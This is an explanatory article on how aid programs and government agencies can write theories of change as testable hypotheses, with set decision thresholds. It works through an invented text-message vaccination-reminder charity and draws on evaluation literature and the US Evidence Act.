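# Treating a theory of change as a hypothesis: how aid programs, grantmakers and alignment research groups test and revise their causal plans

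## What a theory of change is, and what treating it as a hypothesis means

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an organization expects its activities to lead to the result it wants, including the steps in between and the assumptions behind them. Aid agencies, charities and foundations write them when they design programs, usually as a diagram with a few pages of explanation, and evaluators later use them to decide what to measure. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012), which drew on interviews with staff at 25 organizations, found no single definition or method. Some interviewees wanted a logical map from activities to results, while others wanted a broader conversation about how change happens.

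Many organizations file their theory of change when a donor approves the grant. A few treat it as a hypothesis, meaning a claim about cause and effect that the program's own results could show to be wrong.

### The vocabulary

Most theories of change borrow their terms from the "results chain", which the OECD's committee of donor governments defined in 2002. *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), an INTRAC guide for charities, defines inputs as the money, people and materials an organization uses, and activities as the work it does with them. Outputs are the products or services that result, outcomes are the short- or medium-term effects of the outputs, and impact is the long-term effect, good or bad, intended or not.

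In practice, the boundaries between these categories can be unclear. For example, a well-performed eye operation is an output for a charity that operates on patients and an outcome for a charity that trains surgeons. Nigel Simister, writing for INTRAC, prefers a simpler rule in which outputs are what an agency delivers and largely controls, impact is lasting change in people's lives, and outcomes are everything in between. This rule is useful for testing a theory because it separates outputs from outcomes at the point where the agency's control ends.

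In a fictional rural district, many infants start their vaccinations but too few finish them, so a charity texts parents a few days before each appointment. (The charity and all figures about it and the district are also invented.) The program's activity is sending the messages, and its output is the messages that reach parents' phones. The outcomes range from parents reading the messages to children completing the vaccination schedule. The impact is fewer children getting sick or dying from measles and whooping cough.

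A causal link is one step in such a chain, from a cause to the effect that people expect it to have. An assumption is a condition that has to hold for a link to work, and program staff often leave it unsaid. The reminder program has five links, each with assumptions of its own:

1. **The messages arrive.** The charity assumes that parents still use the phone numbers they gave the clinic at the birth.
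2. **Parents read and believe them.** They can read the language, and they trust the sender.
3. **Parents bring the child.** Forgetting is the main reason for missed appointments, and distance, lost wages or fear of side effects are not.
4. **The clinic has vaccine and staff.** Text messages do nothing to bring this about. The charity is relying on the health ministry.
5. **The child completes the schedule.** A family that comes once will come again, several times, over many months.

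Some people drop out at every step of a chain like this, so a plan can fail most of the people it is for even when each step looks likely to work. If 90 percent of the families who reach each step complete it, about 59 percent complete all five (0.9⁵). If 80 percent do, about 33 percent complete all five.

### From community programs to donor requirements

Evaluators had been writing about "program theory" since the 1960s, but the strand called theory of change spread in the 1990s from a project of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organization. Foundations were then paying for "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs in one poor neighborhood at once. Evaluators could not randomly assign whole neighborhoods to a program, and crime and graduation rates changed for many reasons unrelated to the program.

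In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss asked evaluators to set out the beliefs behind a program in as much detail as they could, then collect data on each one to find out which ones fail to hold. The essay's main example divides a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen "micro-steps": they hear about the training, sign up, attend, learn, look for work, find employers who will hire them, and so on. Because so many of these steps can fail, Weiss was not surprised that the best such programs raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent. The scheme also assumed that the problem was young people's lack of skills and work habits. If the main problem was instead a shortage of jobs, even perfect training would not help much.

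Theories of change were treated as hypotheses from the start. Weiss read the documents of the community initiatives and identified seven assumptions, the first being that about half a million dollars per community per year could make a significant difference. Weiss called them hypotheses and noted that earlier research supported some and contradicted others. Not all of them needed a new test. Evaluators of a program that helps people stop smoking, for example, do not study whether stopping is good for health, because other researchers have already established that. Likewise, the reminder charity can take it as known that vaccines prevent measles and focus on testing the five links.

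Connell and Kubisch, who also took part in the Aspen work, set three criteria for a theory of change in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (1998). It should be plausible (evidence and common sense suggest the activities would work), doable (the resources exist) and testable (an evaluator could track it). They found that people agreed easily on the distant goal and the first activities but had the most trouble with the steps in between.

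Donors adopted the idea later. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) began working with it formally in 2010, and Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, reports that DFID seems to have required theories of change before most other donors did. The idea appealed partly because people were dissatisfied with the logframe, a table of objectives and indicators that donors use to hold programs to targets. People who spoke to Vogel thought the logframe had once demanded serious analysis but had become contract paperwork. Before donors made the theory of change compulsory, these people predicted that doing so would turn it into paperwork too.

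### Adaptive management

Adaptive management, an idea from ecology, means running a program so that what people learn during the work changes what they do next. In 1973, C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, published a paper on resilience, or how ecosystems take shocks, reorganize and keep working, up to a breaking point that managers may not see coming. The term "adaptive management" first appeared in Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978).

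The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats Canadian conifers, was one of the book's main cases. Managers sprayed it with insecticide for years. The spraying preserved the forest industry and many jobs but left the forest more vulnerable to new outbreaks, according to *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of the book from IIASA, the Austrian research institute that hosted much of the work. The managers had carried out their policy well, but their assumption about how the forest would respond was wrong, and by then they had few easy alternatives.

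Holling's remedy was to design policies that both deliver something useful and test whatever managers are unsure about. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, report mixed results. In New Brunswick, the budworm experiments went ahead and managers rebuilt their monitoring. In the Florida Everglades, the experiments did not go ahead, which they blame on politics among four levels of government and the lack of a leader who could survive it. As a founder of the method, Holling has reason to blame politics first, but the comparison is still useful because, by their account, both projects had sound analysis and only New Brunswick acted on it.

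They also recall that granting agencies' staff would blanch when they asked what results to expect and heard "wait and see". A theory of change gives such a funder a better answer by setting out what the program's staff expect to happen, in what order and why, so that a change of plan can be judged against those expectations. Development writers had been calling for flexible, learning-based programs since at least the early 1980s, and OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) now has entries for both terms.

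### Winning funds, planning delivery, stating a hypothesis

One document can serve all three purposes, but each rewards a different kind of writing.

The reminder charity has a better chance of winning funding if it claims broadly that its messages "empower parents and strengthen the health system" than if it makes a precise claim, especially if the donor's strategy mentions those aims. Valters saw such broad claims at the Asia Foundation, a nonprofit whose programs he studied in four countries. In Sri Lanka, the foundation claimed that supporting community mediation would improve social harmony and relations between state and society. It had little evidence for either, but better state-society relations were a strategic priority of its funder, DFID. In Timor-Leste, an academic adviser had made the theory deliberately "abstract" and "nebulous". One staff member knew of "no particular tool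 to go back and look at whether [the theory] is right", and said donors used it to see whether a program was justifiable. Others at the foundation had started out equally skeptical but came to find the exercise useful because it made them ask why they were doing the work.

The charity needs a schedule to plan delivery: collect 8,000 phone numbers by March, sign a contract with the phone company, and send the first messages in April. Staff can fall behind schedule or overspend, but the schedule contains no claims about parents that could turn out to be false. BetterEvaluation's *Describe the theory of change*, a guide for managers who commission evaluations, warns against stopping at a list of activities with arrows pointing to the goal.

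The hypothesis behind the same program is that parents miss appointments mainly because they forget, so parents who get a reminder will come more often than they would have without one. That could be wrong, and it is a modest claim to call a theory. Cieslik and Leeuwis, in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, point out that "theory" in everyday speech means a hunch, while a scientific theory is an explanation that people can test repeatedly and that holds beyond a single case. Most theories of change are much closer to hunches. Valters (2015), in *Theories of Change*, calls them "hypotheses about change, not fixed theories", which seems about right.

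An organization that treats its theory of change as a hypothesis has to write the theory down before the results come in because, as Connell and Kubisch observe, evaluators and program staff are very good at explaining afterwards why things turned out as they did. It also has to specify what it is not claiming. Weiss warns that otherwise nobody will be able to say which findings support the theory and which count against it.

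The organization also has to check the middle of the chain while there is still time to act. INTRAC gives the example of a project that distributes seeds to raise farmers' living standards. If staff find early on that farmers are not planting the seeds, they can change something, but if they wait to measure living standards at the end, they learn only that the project failed. The organization also has to name rival explanations for its findings. The World Bank's *Developing Program Theories*, an appendix to a guide on evaluation methods, warns that program theories are prone to confirmation bias, with rival explanations discussed poorly or left out, and that some parts of them are often untestable.

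Last, the organization has to be willing to change the theory, but stating and revising a theory both carry risks. Weiss expected groups that spelled out their assumptions in public to attract political attacks. Valters found that staff were reluctant to change a theory because doing so might cause trouble with the donor who had approved it.

A more basic objection is that nobody can write a five-year hypothesis for a program that will, and should, change as it goes. Connell and Kubisch had heard this from the community initiatives, which usually answered questions about year five by saying to ask again in year four. They replied that the first version is a map of mostly unknown territory and will have to be redrawn, but that investors still need some basis for judging whether the program is likely to reach its goals. An organization therefore doesn't have to keep its first theory, but at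 any given time it needs one specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong.

### Implementation failure and theory failure

Suppose that after a year of reminders the share of children who complete the schedule is still 60 percent, and nothing else in the district has changed. The charity knows that its program did not work, but not yet whether its theory was wrong.

World Bank evaluators separate two explanations. In an implementation failure, the program did not deliver its outputs as designed, so the theory never had a proper test. In a theory failure, the program delivered them and an expected effect did not follow. The two can occur together. Which one the charity is looking at depends on where the chain broke:

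| What the charity finds | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Three in ten messages arrived, because most of the phone numbers were out of date | Implementation failure. Whether reminders work is still an open question |
| Nearly all arrived, and parents read and believed them, but the clinic is three hours away on foot and they stayed home | Theory failure at link 3. Forgetting was not the main obstacle |
| Six in ten arrived, and the parents who got them came no more often than the rest | Probably both |
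| Parents came, and the clinic had run out of vaccine | Depends on what the charity had undertaken to do |

The failure in the last row could be classified either way. If the charity promised only to send messages, it kept its promise, but its assumption that the clinic would be ready was wrong, which is a theory failure at link 4. If the charity had also agreed to keep the clinic stocked, the same empty refrigerator is an implementation failure. The classification therefore depends on what the organization said it would deliver, and an organization that never wrote this down can later choose whichever classification suits it.

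A theory failure can also be narrower than it first appears. BetterEvaluation distinguishes a change theory, the mechanism by which people come to act differently, from an action theory, the way a program triggers that mechanism. Suppose the text messages arrive but many parents cannot read. The program ran as designed, so its failure at link 2 is a theory failure. The action theory failed because it assumed that a text message would remind parents. The change theory, that parents forget and would come if something reminded them, is still untested, and a recorded voice call might test it.

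Success needs the same scrutiny. Cieslik and Leeuwis note that a program can work in a way its theory never described, even when a rigorous trial has confirmed that it worked. For example, completion could rise to 75 percent because the nurses heard that reminders were going out and began to open the clinic on the advertised days. Parents had stopped coming because it was so often closed, not because they forgot appointments. The charity would credit its messages and take them to a neighboring district where the clinic already opens on time, and they would have no effect there.

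## Writing the theory so that evidence can count against it

The charity that credited its messages with a rise in attendance caused by the nurses' better opening hours could have guarded against this mistake. Before sending any messages, it could have written down that attendance might also rise because the clinic was open more often, and asked someone to record when it opened. WHO's *How to develop an evidence-informed theory of change for health* (2024) warns that many organizations drafting a theory of change rely heavily on a single earlier study, or on the views of one group, and ignore everything else.

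### The drafting procedure

Drafters start from the result and work back, asking at each step what has to happen just before it. WHO recommends this because it exposes gaps that people miss when they start from the activity they already have in mind. The reminder charity, for example, could easily forget the vaccine if it planned forward from messages to parents to vaccinated children. Starting instead from a child getting the last dose, it has to ask who gives the dose and where it comes from.

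The charity then writes each link as a claim that could be false. Suppose its first draft of link 3 reads:

> Reminders encourage parents to take an active part in their children's vaccination.

Almost any finding would fit this. If attendance stays flat, the charity can still say that parents felt encouraged. Here is a version that could fail:

> Parents miss appointments mainly because they forget. Among infants with clinic appointments between April and September, 80 percent of those whose parents get a text will come within a week of their appointment date, compared with 70 percent of those whose parents do not.

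The charity can get its comparison group by drawing lots for which families receive messages in the first six months. If about 70 percent of both groups come, and the parents did receive and read the messages, the claim is wrong. (What the charity would then do is a separate decision, which it should also make in advance.)

The next step is to write down the assumptions under each link. For a program that sends emails, WHO lists some that are easy to overlook: people can read, they use email, spam filters let the message through, and the internet works. *How We Model Matters* (Lemire, Porowski and Mumma, 2023) gives a set of prompts from the evaluator John Mayne: what has to be true for the program to reach people, for those people to become able to act differently, for them to do so, for them to benefit, and for the benefit to improve their lives?

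An assumption also needs a reason. In *Let's bring back theory to theory of change*, a post first published by 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, the economist Brown complains that many theories of change contain assumptions but no theory. One of Brown's examples is farmer field schools, which teach better methods to some farmers. The case for their cost-effectiveness depends on those farmers teaching their neighbors, and Brown asks why farmers would help their competitors. A 3ie review found that the schools helped the farmers who attended, but found no evidence that neighbors did better. Competition may not be the reason, since farming methods can also be hard to pass on in conversation. But anyone who had asked why the neighbors would learn would have known to check that link early.

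To find the load-bearing assumptions, the charity supposes that each one in turn is false while the rest hold, and asks whether the plan still works. The program loses some of its effect if a few days' notice turns out to be worse than one day's, but nearly all of it if parents stay home because the clinic is too far away. Every link in a single chain has at least one assumption whose failure would do that much damage, so the charity has to choose which of them to focus on. Lemire and colleagues suggest giving most detail to assumptions that the program cannot succeed without or that outside events could easily make false. The assumption about vaccine supply meets both criteria. BetterEvaluation adds that evaluators can first compare the theory with existing data to decide which assumptions need new data.

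The charity also names rival explanations for the result it hopes to see. Lemire and colleagues separate these from external factors. A flooded road is an external factor because it stops the messages from having their effect, whereas a measles outbreak that frightens parents into coming is a rival explanation because it raises attendance without the messages. Including a rival explanation in a draft is useful only if the charity lists evidence it can look for. A measles scare should bring in families who got no text as well as families who did. If parents with working phone numbers were already keener, they should have come more often before the first message too.

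The last step is to say what the charity should observe and by when, because without dates it can always say that it is too early to tell. WHO asks for a target for each indicator, with a method and a time for measuring it. Effects may come late, or appear early and fade, so the dates should follow from the theory. The phone company can report within days whether messages arrived, but the charity can't measure attendance until September or know how many children completed the schedule until the following year.

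### The probability of a chain of links

The charity can estimate its confidence in the whole chain with the same arithmetic that showed how many families drop out along the way. If its staff give each of the five links a 0.8 chance of holding, and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Suppose a staff member then talks to parents at the market and comes to doubt that forgetting is the main problem. If the team lowers link 3 to 0.4, the chance for the whole chain falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.16, half of what it was.

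Links are independent if learning whether one holds doesn't change the chance that the others do. Often they aren't independent. Links 2 and 5, for example, may both depend on whether families trust the clinic. If those two always hold or fail together, the chain in effect has four links, and the chance that it holds is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. That chance rises to 0.8 if all five links hold or fail together, and falls to zero if each link fails in a different fifth of the possible cases. The charity can avoid assuming independence by estimating the chance of each link assuming the earlier ones held, then multiplying those estimates. The product is still only the chance that this particular route works, and vaccination could rise by another route.

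The weakest link is worth testing early because the whole chain can never be more likely to hold than that link. Raising link 3 from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the plan's chances, while making certain that the messages arrive would raise them only from 0.16 to 0.20. Testing the weakest link first also saves money when the tests cost the same. If tests of link 1 and link 3 cost $2,000 each, and the charity stops if the first one fails, starting with link 3 costs $2,800 on average, because there is a 0.4 chance of paying for the second test. Starting with link 1 costs $3,600. A stronger link can be worth testing first if its test is much cheaper. If the charity could test link 1 by checking a sample of phone numbers for $200, it should start there, because the average cost would be $1,800, compared with $2,080 if it started with link 3.

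In choosing which links to test, the charity should consider how uncertain each one is as well as how weak. If the health ministry has already announced that there will be no vaccine until next year, link 4 is very weak, but testing it would waste money and the charity needs another plan. Two other links might both be estimated at 0.8, one from several good trials in similar districts and the other from a hunch. More data will barely change the first estimate, but a week of interviews might move the second to 0.4 or 0.95, so the charity should test the second link first.

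All these numbers are guesses, and the second decimal place means nothing. They are still worth writing down, because if one team member puts link 3 at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.3, the team has found something to test.

### What organizations write in practice

Valters's 2014 study of the Asia Foundation covered community mediation in Nepal and Sri Lanka, conflict management in the Philippines, and local government and community policing in Timor-Leste. Researchers from a London School of Economics program generally spent three months in a country. Valters drew on their findings, interviewed foundation and DFID staff, and spent six months at the foundation's Sri Lanka office.

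He concluded that the exercise can make room for critical thought but can also create "an illusion of serious reflection", in which staff and donors go through the steps without thinking hard about how power shifts in practice or how local people see change happening. Usually a few country staff wrote the theory, with little involvement from the people the program was for. In Nepal, program staff and even the local mediators came to repeat claims that lacked strong evidence when they talked about their work. In the Philippines office, by contrast, one program director described sometimes going through three versions in a day, and said it helped that the office never had to publish them.

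One of the Philippine theories was that supporting community-led efforts to improve relations with the security forces would make violent incidents less common and less severe. This is much better than a claim about "social harmony" because people can count violent incidents. But in its basic form, the theory didn't specify how large the decline would be or when it would happen, and a ceasefire negotiated elsewhere could have caused the same decline.

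The study covers a single organization, which helped run the research, and does not compare programs' results. It is good evidence that the exercise can be hollow, but it does not show how often that happens or whether better theories lead to better programs.

A newer review by Vadrevu and two colleagues at 3ie (2024) gives some idea of how common the gaps are. It covered 92 impact evaluations of childhood immunization programs in 11 low- and middle-income countries. Several of these programs sent text-message reminders much like the invented charity's.

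| What the evaluation contained | Number out of 92 |
|---|---|
| A theory of change or logic model | 18 |
| No account of how the program was expected to work | 23 |
| Explicit assumptions | 19 |
| A measurement of at least one step between the activity and vaccination | 40 |

Only 3 of the 47 large programs had a theory of change, against 15 of the 45 smaller ones. Of the 18 evaluations with a theory, 13 measured at least one intermediate step, compared with 27 of the other 74. This doesn't show that drawing up a theory causes people to measure more, since careful evaluators probably do both. Vadrevu could count only what evaluations and related documents reported. Half of the programs began before 2010, so current practice may be better.

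One of the reminder trials, in Guatemala, ran into the problem at link 4. Political instability led to unusually severe vaccine shortages, which made it hard for the researchers to track how many children completed particular vaccines.

### Valters's four principles

In a 2015 paper for ODI, a London think tank, Valters drew on the Asia Foundation research and a workshop to propose four principles:

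1. **Focus on process.** To keep the theory in use after the start, Valters suggests that field staff keep short diaries of problems and local changes, and that nobody erase old versions of the theory.
2. **Prioritize learning.** Donors could hold a program accountable for how much it has learned and how it has adapted. Staff should go looking for how change happens locally, instead of for evidence that fits the donor's story.
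3. **Be locally led.** Peace Direct, a peacebuilding charity, talks with its local partners about what they do and why before it mentions the words "theory of change".
4. **Think compass, not map.** Staff should expect the route to change. For example, it is well known that giving birth in a health center makes it less likely that a mother will die, but what gets women to a decent health center varies from place to place. A program can try out several theories about that one step.

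The first three principles fit easily with a testable theory. Consulting parents is also an easy way to test link 3, since they know better than anyone whether they forget. The fourth is riskier, because a team can claim to be following a compass almost wherever it goes. It works in the health center example because each competing theory is specific enough for evidence to count against it. Valters offers the principles as starting points for debate, and the paper does not compare programs that follow them with programs that don't.

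### The objection that diagrams impose false order

Change often doesn't follow the sequence that boxes and arrows suggest, in which each step produces the next. Valters cites a warning from the aid charity CARE that theories of change can encourage overly linear thinking about places in conflict. Some people at the 2015 workshop also doubted that elaborate diagrams were useful. The diagrams can give the people who helped draw them a sense of achievement but mean little to anyone else.

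The five links in the reminder program's theory leave out feedback. If the messages work, more parents come on the same day, the lines get longer, the vaccine runs out sooner, and some families give up and don't return. Lemire and colleagues describe causal loop diagrams, which can show feedback and delays. They think an ordinary theory of change is adequate for a program that just has many parts, but that a program whose parts react to each other probably needs loops or a hybrid. They also warn that hybrid diagrams can overwhelm readers who don't know the technique. Loops can also make a theory harder to refute. If reminders both fill the clinic and drive people away, then a rise, a fall or no change in attendance would fit the diagram, unless someone says beforehand which effect should be larger and when.

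Another reply is that the diagram is only a small part of the work. Valters grants that listing every assumption is close to impossible, but thinks a team can still review the ones that bear on its next decision. In *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, a response to the Asia Foundation study, Green (2014) calls a good theory of change "a kind of 'iteration engine'" that makes room for staff to reflect and adjust. On this view, a simple chain is acceptable even where the world is messier, as long as staff compare it with what happens and redraw it.

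These replies work less well when nobody can say what the next link would be, as when a program tries to broker peace between groups that have just begun to talk. If the team drew a full causal chain at that point, it would be making it up. It can still write a testable claim about the next few months, such as who will come to the second meeting and why, and leave the later steps blank until it knows more.

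## Setting learning questions and decision points in advance

The reminder charity has predicted that its messages will raise attendance, but it hasn't yet said what it will do if they don't. If it waits for the results, the staff who built the program will set the standard for success already knowing whether the program meets it. The charity can prevent this by setting a decision point, which is a date or event, fixed in advance, when it will use specified evidence to decide whether to continue, change or stop the program.

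### From an uncertain link to a learning question

A learning question is a question about an uncertain link whose answer could affect a decision. The charity's weakest link is the third, that parents miss appointments mainly because they forget. To turn it into a learning question, staff start with a choice they will have to make anyway, whether to pay for another year of messages. They test the link on the measles appointment at nine months because only about half of families come within a week of the date.

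| Part | What the charity writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Do reminders bring more infants to the measles appointment on time? |
| Decision | Send messages to every family next year, or stop and spend the money on a mobile clinic |
| Date | October 15, two weeks before next year's phone contract is due |
| Evidence | Clinic records for 400 families who got messages and 400 who did not, with lots deciding who got them |
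| Threshold | Continue if on-time attendance is at least 4 percentage points higher among families who got messages |
| Who decides | The charity's director, not the manager who runs the messages |

The charity should also specify that the threshold doesn't apply if fewer than, say, 80 percent of the messages arrived, because a poor result could then be an implementation failure. In that case, the director would fix the phone numbers and run the test again.

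### The threshold calculation

Suppose the charity hopes for a rise of 8 points. Even if reminders do nothing, attendance in the two groups will probably differ a little, because one will happen to contain more families who were coming anyway. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For two groups of *n* families each, with attendance near 50 percent, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n* + 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = √(0.5 / *n*)

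With 400 families in each group, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the charity repeated the test many times, the measured rises would form a bell curve around the true rise, with that spread. The threshold of 4 points is about 1.13 standard errors below the hoped-for 8, and about 87 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so a program with the full effect passes about 87 percent of the time. The threshold is also about 1.13 standard errors above zero, so a program with no effect passes about 13 percent of the time.

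| Families in each group | Threshold | Full 8-point effect passes | Useless program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 points | 96% | 29% |
| 400 | 4 points | 87% | 13% |
| 400 | 6 points | 71% | 4% |
| 200 | 4 points | 79% | 21% |
| 800 | 4 points | 95% | 5% |

Moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. A larger sample makes both rarer, but the charity needs four times as many families to halve the standard error.

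A threshold of 4 points, halfway between 0 and 8, suits a charity that thinks dropping a working program is as bad as keeping a useless one. If it thinks dropping a working program is three times as bad, and considers the program equally likely to work or not, the best threshold is about 2.3 points (4 − 3.54² / 8 × ln 3). The rule is least reliable for effects between 0 and 8. With the 4-point threshold, a program with a true rise of 4 points passes half the time.

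These figures also assume that the charity draws lots family by family. If it draws lots among villages and then checks 20 families in each, it learns less from each family, because neighbors who share a bad road will tend to come or stay home together. With a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbors, 400 families provide about as much information as 205 families assigned individually (400 / (1 + 19 × 0.05)), so the 200-family row would roughly apply.

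### When a question is not worth asking

A question is worth paying for only if at least one possible answer would change what the charity does. Suppose staff want to survey parents about whether they like the messages. If the charity would keep sending the same messages even if most parents disliked them, as long as attendance was up, the survey would change nothing. It would be worth running if the charity were ready to reword the messages. An answer can also come too late to be useful. If the charity had already signed a two-year phone contract that it couldn't cancel, it couldn't save that money by acting on the October result.

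The same principle gives a rough value for the attendance test. Suppose another year of messages costs $20,000 and, if reminders work, leads to vaccinations that the charity values at $60,000. The charity then gains $40,000 if reminders work and loses $20,000 if they don't. At even odds, continuing without a test gains $10,000 on average. Following the 4-point rule gains 0.5 × 0.87 × $40,000 − 0.5 × 0.13 × $20,000 = $16,100, so the test is worth up to about $6,100. Doubling each group to 800 would add a little over $2,000, which may or may not cover the cost of looking up 800 more records.

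Now suppose the charity is already 95 percent sure that reminders work. Continuing without a test gains $37,000 on average, while obeying the rule gains about $32,900, because the rule would sometimes stop a program that works. A failed test would lower the charity's confidence, but not by enough to make stopping the better choice. It would continue either way, so it should spend the money on testing a different link. (It might also ask why it is so sure.)

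### Pre-analysis plans in trials

Before seeing the results, researchers who run trials often write a pre-analysis plan that states the main outcome, the groups they will compare and the statistical methods they will use. The plan is dated and usually filed in a public registry. Without one, they can try several analyses and report the one that looks best. If the reminder charity measured five unrelated outcomes and continued when any of them rose by 4 points, a useless program would pass about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵) instead of 13 percent.

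A pre-analysis plan specifies how researchers will analyze the data, but usually not what anyone will do with the result. An organization can commit to an action by setting a decision point, but a loosely defined analysis can undermine that commitment. For example, "on time" might mean within a week or within a month, and staff could include or exclude families who moved away. If they settle these definitions in October, they can shift the result by a few points without lying. The charity therefore needs both a pre-analysis plan and a decision point, though for a program this small both would fit on one page.

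### Learning agendas in the US government

The *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* requires large federal agencies to choose their questions in advance. Each agency's strategic plan must list the policy questions the agency intends to gather evidence on, the data and methods it may use, the obstacles it expects and the steps it will take. Officials call this a learning agenda. Agencies must also publish a yearly evaluation plan and appoint an Evaluation Officer without regard to party. The law does not require agencies to say which answers would change a policy.

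The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the process, has come closer to asking for that. In a chapter of the 2023 budget, OMB argued that agencies should spend their resources on questions whose answers can inform key decisions. OMB's *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025) then merged the learning agenda and the evaluation plan into a single Evidence Plan, which agencies update every year. The plan has three to five priority questions, each tied to a priority of the administration or the agency head. For each question, the agency has to describe its data and methods, finish the work within 12 months and explain how it will use the evidence in decisions. OMB also tells agencies to publish an evaluation's design and methods before it begins, much as they would in a pre-analysis plan, but does not ask them to set thresholds.

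The Department of Labor should be one of the better cases. It set up a central evaluation office in 2010 and, as Irwin and Nightingale (2022), in *Putting it all together*, describe, had a learning agenda process before the law required one. The Department of Labor's *Evidence Plan* for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, asks roughly these five questions:

1. How do incentive payments to employers who take on apprentices work, and what design is appropriate?
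2. What are the outcomes of training programs that closely match employers' needs?
3. What do serious injuries and deaths at mines and industrial sites cost?
4. What keeps small businesses from offering retirement plans, and how could the department reach them better?
5. How much time do unions spend on three annual report forms?

The fifth is the closest to a learning question in the sense used here. The current estimates are over 20 years old and date from an era of paper records, and the department intends to use new ones when it decides what information to require from unions. The first is much further from a learning question, because it leaves whether the payments are effective to later phases. In the first 12 months, staff will review earlier studies and describe how the department's own payments work. Their report will then inform whether the department "would like to proceed" with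 further analysis. The 12-month limit probably encourages this order, since staff can review old studies within a year but a trial of apprenticeships usually takes longer.

None of the five descriptions includes a threshold. The apprenticeship payments, for example, could be extended only if employers offered the money take on at least 10 percent more apprentices than similar employers not offered it.

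The questions also change with the government. The five priority areas in the Department of Labor's *Evidence-Building Plan* (2022), which was meant to run through 2026, included equity in training programs and barriers to women's employment, but neither is among the questions for 2027.

### Whether the answers changed decisions

Most of the evidence comes from the people who answer the learning questions. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in policymaking, surveyed federal evaluation officials in 2024. *Majority of Federal Evaluators Report Evidence Act Supporting Mission-Fulfillment, New Survey Finds* (2024) reports that 83 percent thought the Evidence Act had helped them achieve their missions. They saw the most influence on regulations, strategy and day-to-day operations, and much less on budgets, where a decision to end a program would usually appear. Officials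 who find their work useful may also be more likely to respond. The 2021 survey drew only 21 complete responses from 158 contacts, according to ExecutiveGov.

In *The System for Using Evidence to Improve Federal Programs Has Been Gutted*, LS (2026), a former head of the evaluation office for federal anti-poverty programs, describes how the office worked with state welfare agencies to move from counting job-preparation activities to checking whether people got jobs. The office's research also helped shape a rule on preschool teachers' pay. But LS thinks that many of the law's requirements were underfunded or became symbolic, and that for years many people acted as if posting a report were enough to get it used. The Labor Department's evaluation office makes a similar admission about its own work in a toolkit quoted in Results for America's *Excelling at Criterion 04*, where it writes that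 staff "too often" think about sharing evidence only after the research is done.

*Federal Programs* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that only about a third of federal managers surveyed in 2020 had access to program evaluations. It also finds that programs often track money spent and people served but lack clear goals or data for outcomes.

The system has since shrunk. *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Hart, Stefanik and colleagues, 2026), a Data Foundation brief, found that only ten of the 24 agencies it checked in October 2026 had a current learning agenda or Evidence Plan. Twelve of the 72 posts for evaluation, data and statistical officials were vacant. OMB had told agencies to publish in February, but the Environmental Protection Agency was still inviting comments on a draft in late April (*Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan*, 2026).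 Hart (2026) calculates in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law* that federal employment in occupations that produce or use evidence fell 16.6 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1 percent for the whole government. Those occupations cover about half a million people, and the data do not identify program evaluators separately. LS reports much deeper cuts in some research offices, with the Education Department's losing 90 percent of its staff.

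The law got agencies to write down questions, at least for a while, but there is little evidence that it got them to decide in advance how they would use the answers.

### Campbell's argument for committing to the problem

In *Reforms as experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell explained why officials might avoid honest tests of their programs. Advocates of a reform usually win support by promising that it will work. Most reforms achieve less than promised, so an honest test is dangerous to whoever made the promise. Campbell thought most administrators were therefore wise, from their own point of view, to prefer evaluations whose outcomes they could control. Vague results and poor comparison groups help them because "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance".

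Campbell's remedy was for officials to commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution. They would announce that the problem is serious and that they will try policy A for five years, then switch to policy B if there is no significant improvement. A failed test of policy A would then no longer mean that the official had failed. In another essay, summarized in AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell also urged researchers to evaluate programs rather than the people who run them.

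The reminder charity can do this easily. Its problem is that too few infants finish their vaccinations, and it can name reminders as policy A and the mobile clinic as policy B. Naming policy B in advance also makes the threshold more credible, because staff can see that they will still have work if the reminders fail. The argument is weaker for an organization that exists to deliver one remedy, or whose donor funds only that remedy, because it has no policy B and its director would need unusual courage to set a threshold.

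A rule to switch policies after "no significant improvement" can also reject a program that works. If the charity continued policy A only after a statistically significant rise by the usual two-sided 5 percent standard, the measured rise would have to be at least about 7 points. A program with the full 8-point effect would miss that threshold about 38 percent of the time, and the charity would then abandon a good policy A for an untested policy B.

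### The objection that fixed questions miss surprises

A charity that follows the attendance rule could miss a more effective way to raise attendance. Suppose again that the nurses hear about the reminders and begin to open the clinic on the advertised days. Attendance rises from 50 to 65 percent both among families who got messages and among those who did not. The measured difference is zero, so the charity correctly stops the messages. But a director who looks only at that difference will overlook the 15-point rise that came from opening the clinic on the advertised days, which is more than anyone had hoped for from the messages.

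This is a good reason to collect more data than the rule requires. The charity can record attendance in both groups over time, log when the clinic opens, and have someone talk to parents each month without set questions. The case for leaving the threshold open is weaker, because the discovery about the nurses doesn't make the messages any more effective. It does give the charity a new claim to test, perhaps by paying for regular opening hours in a few villages.

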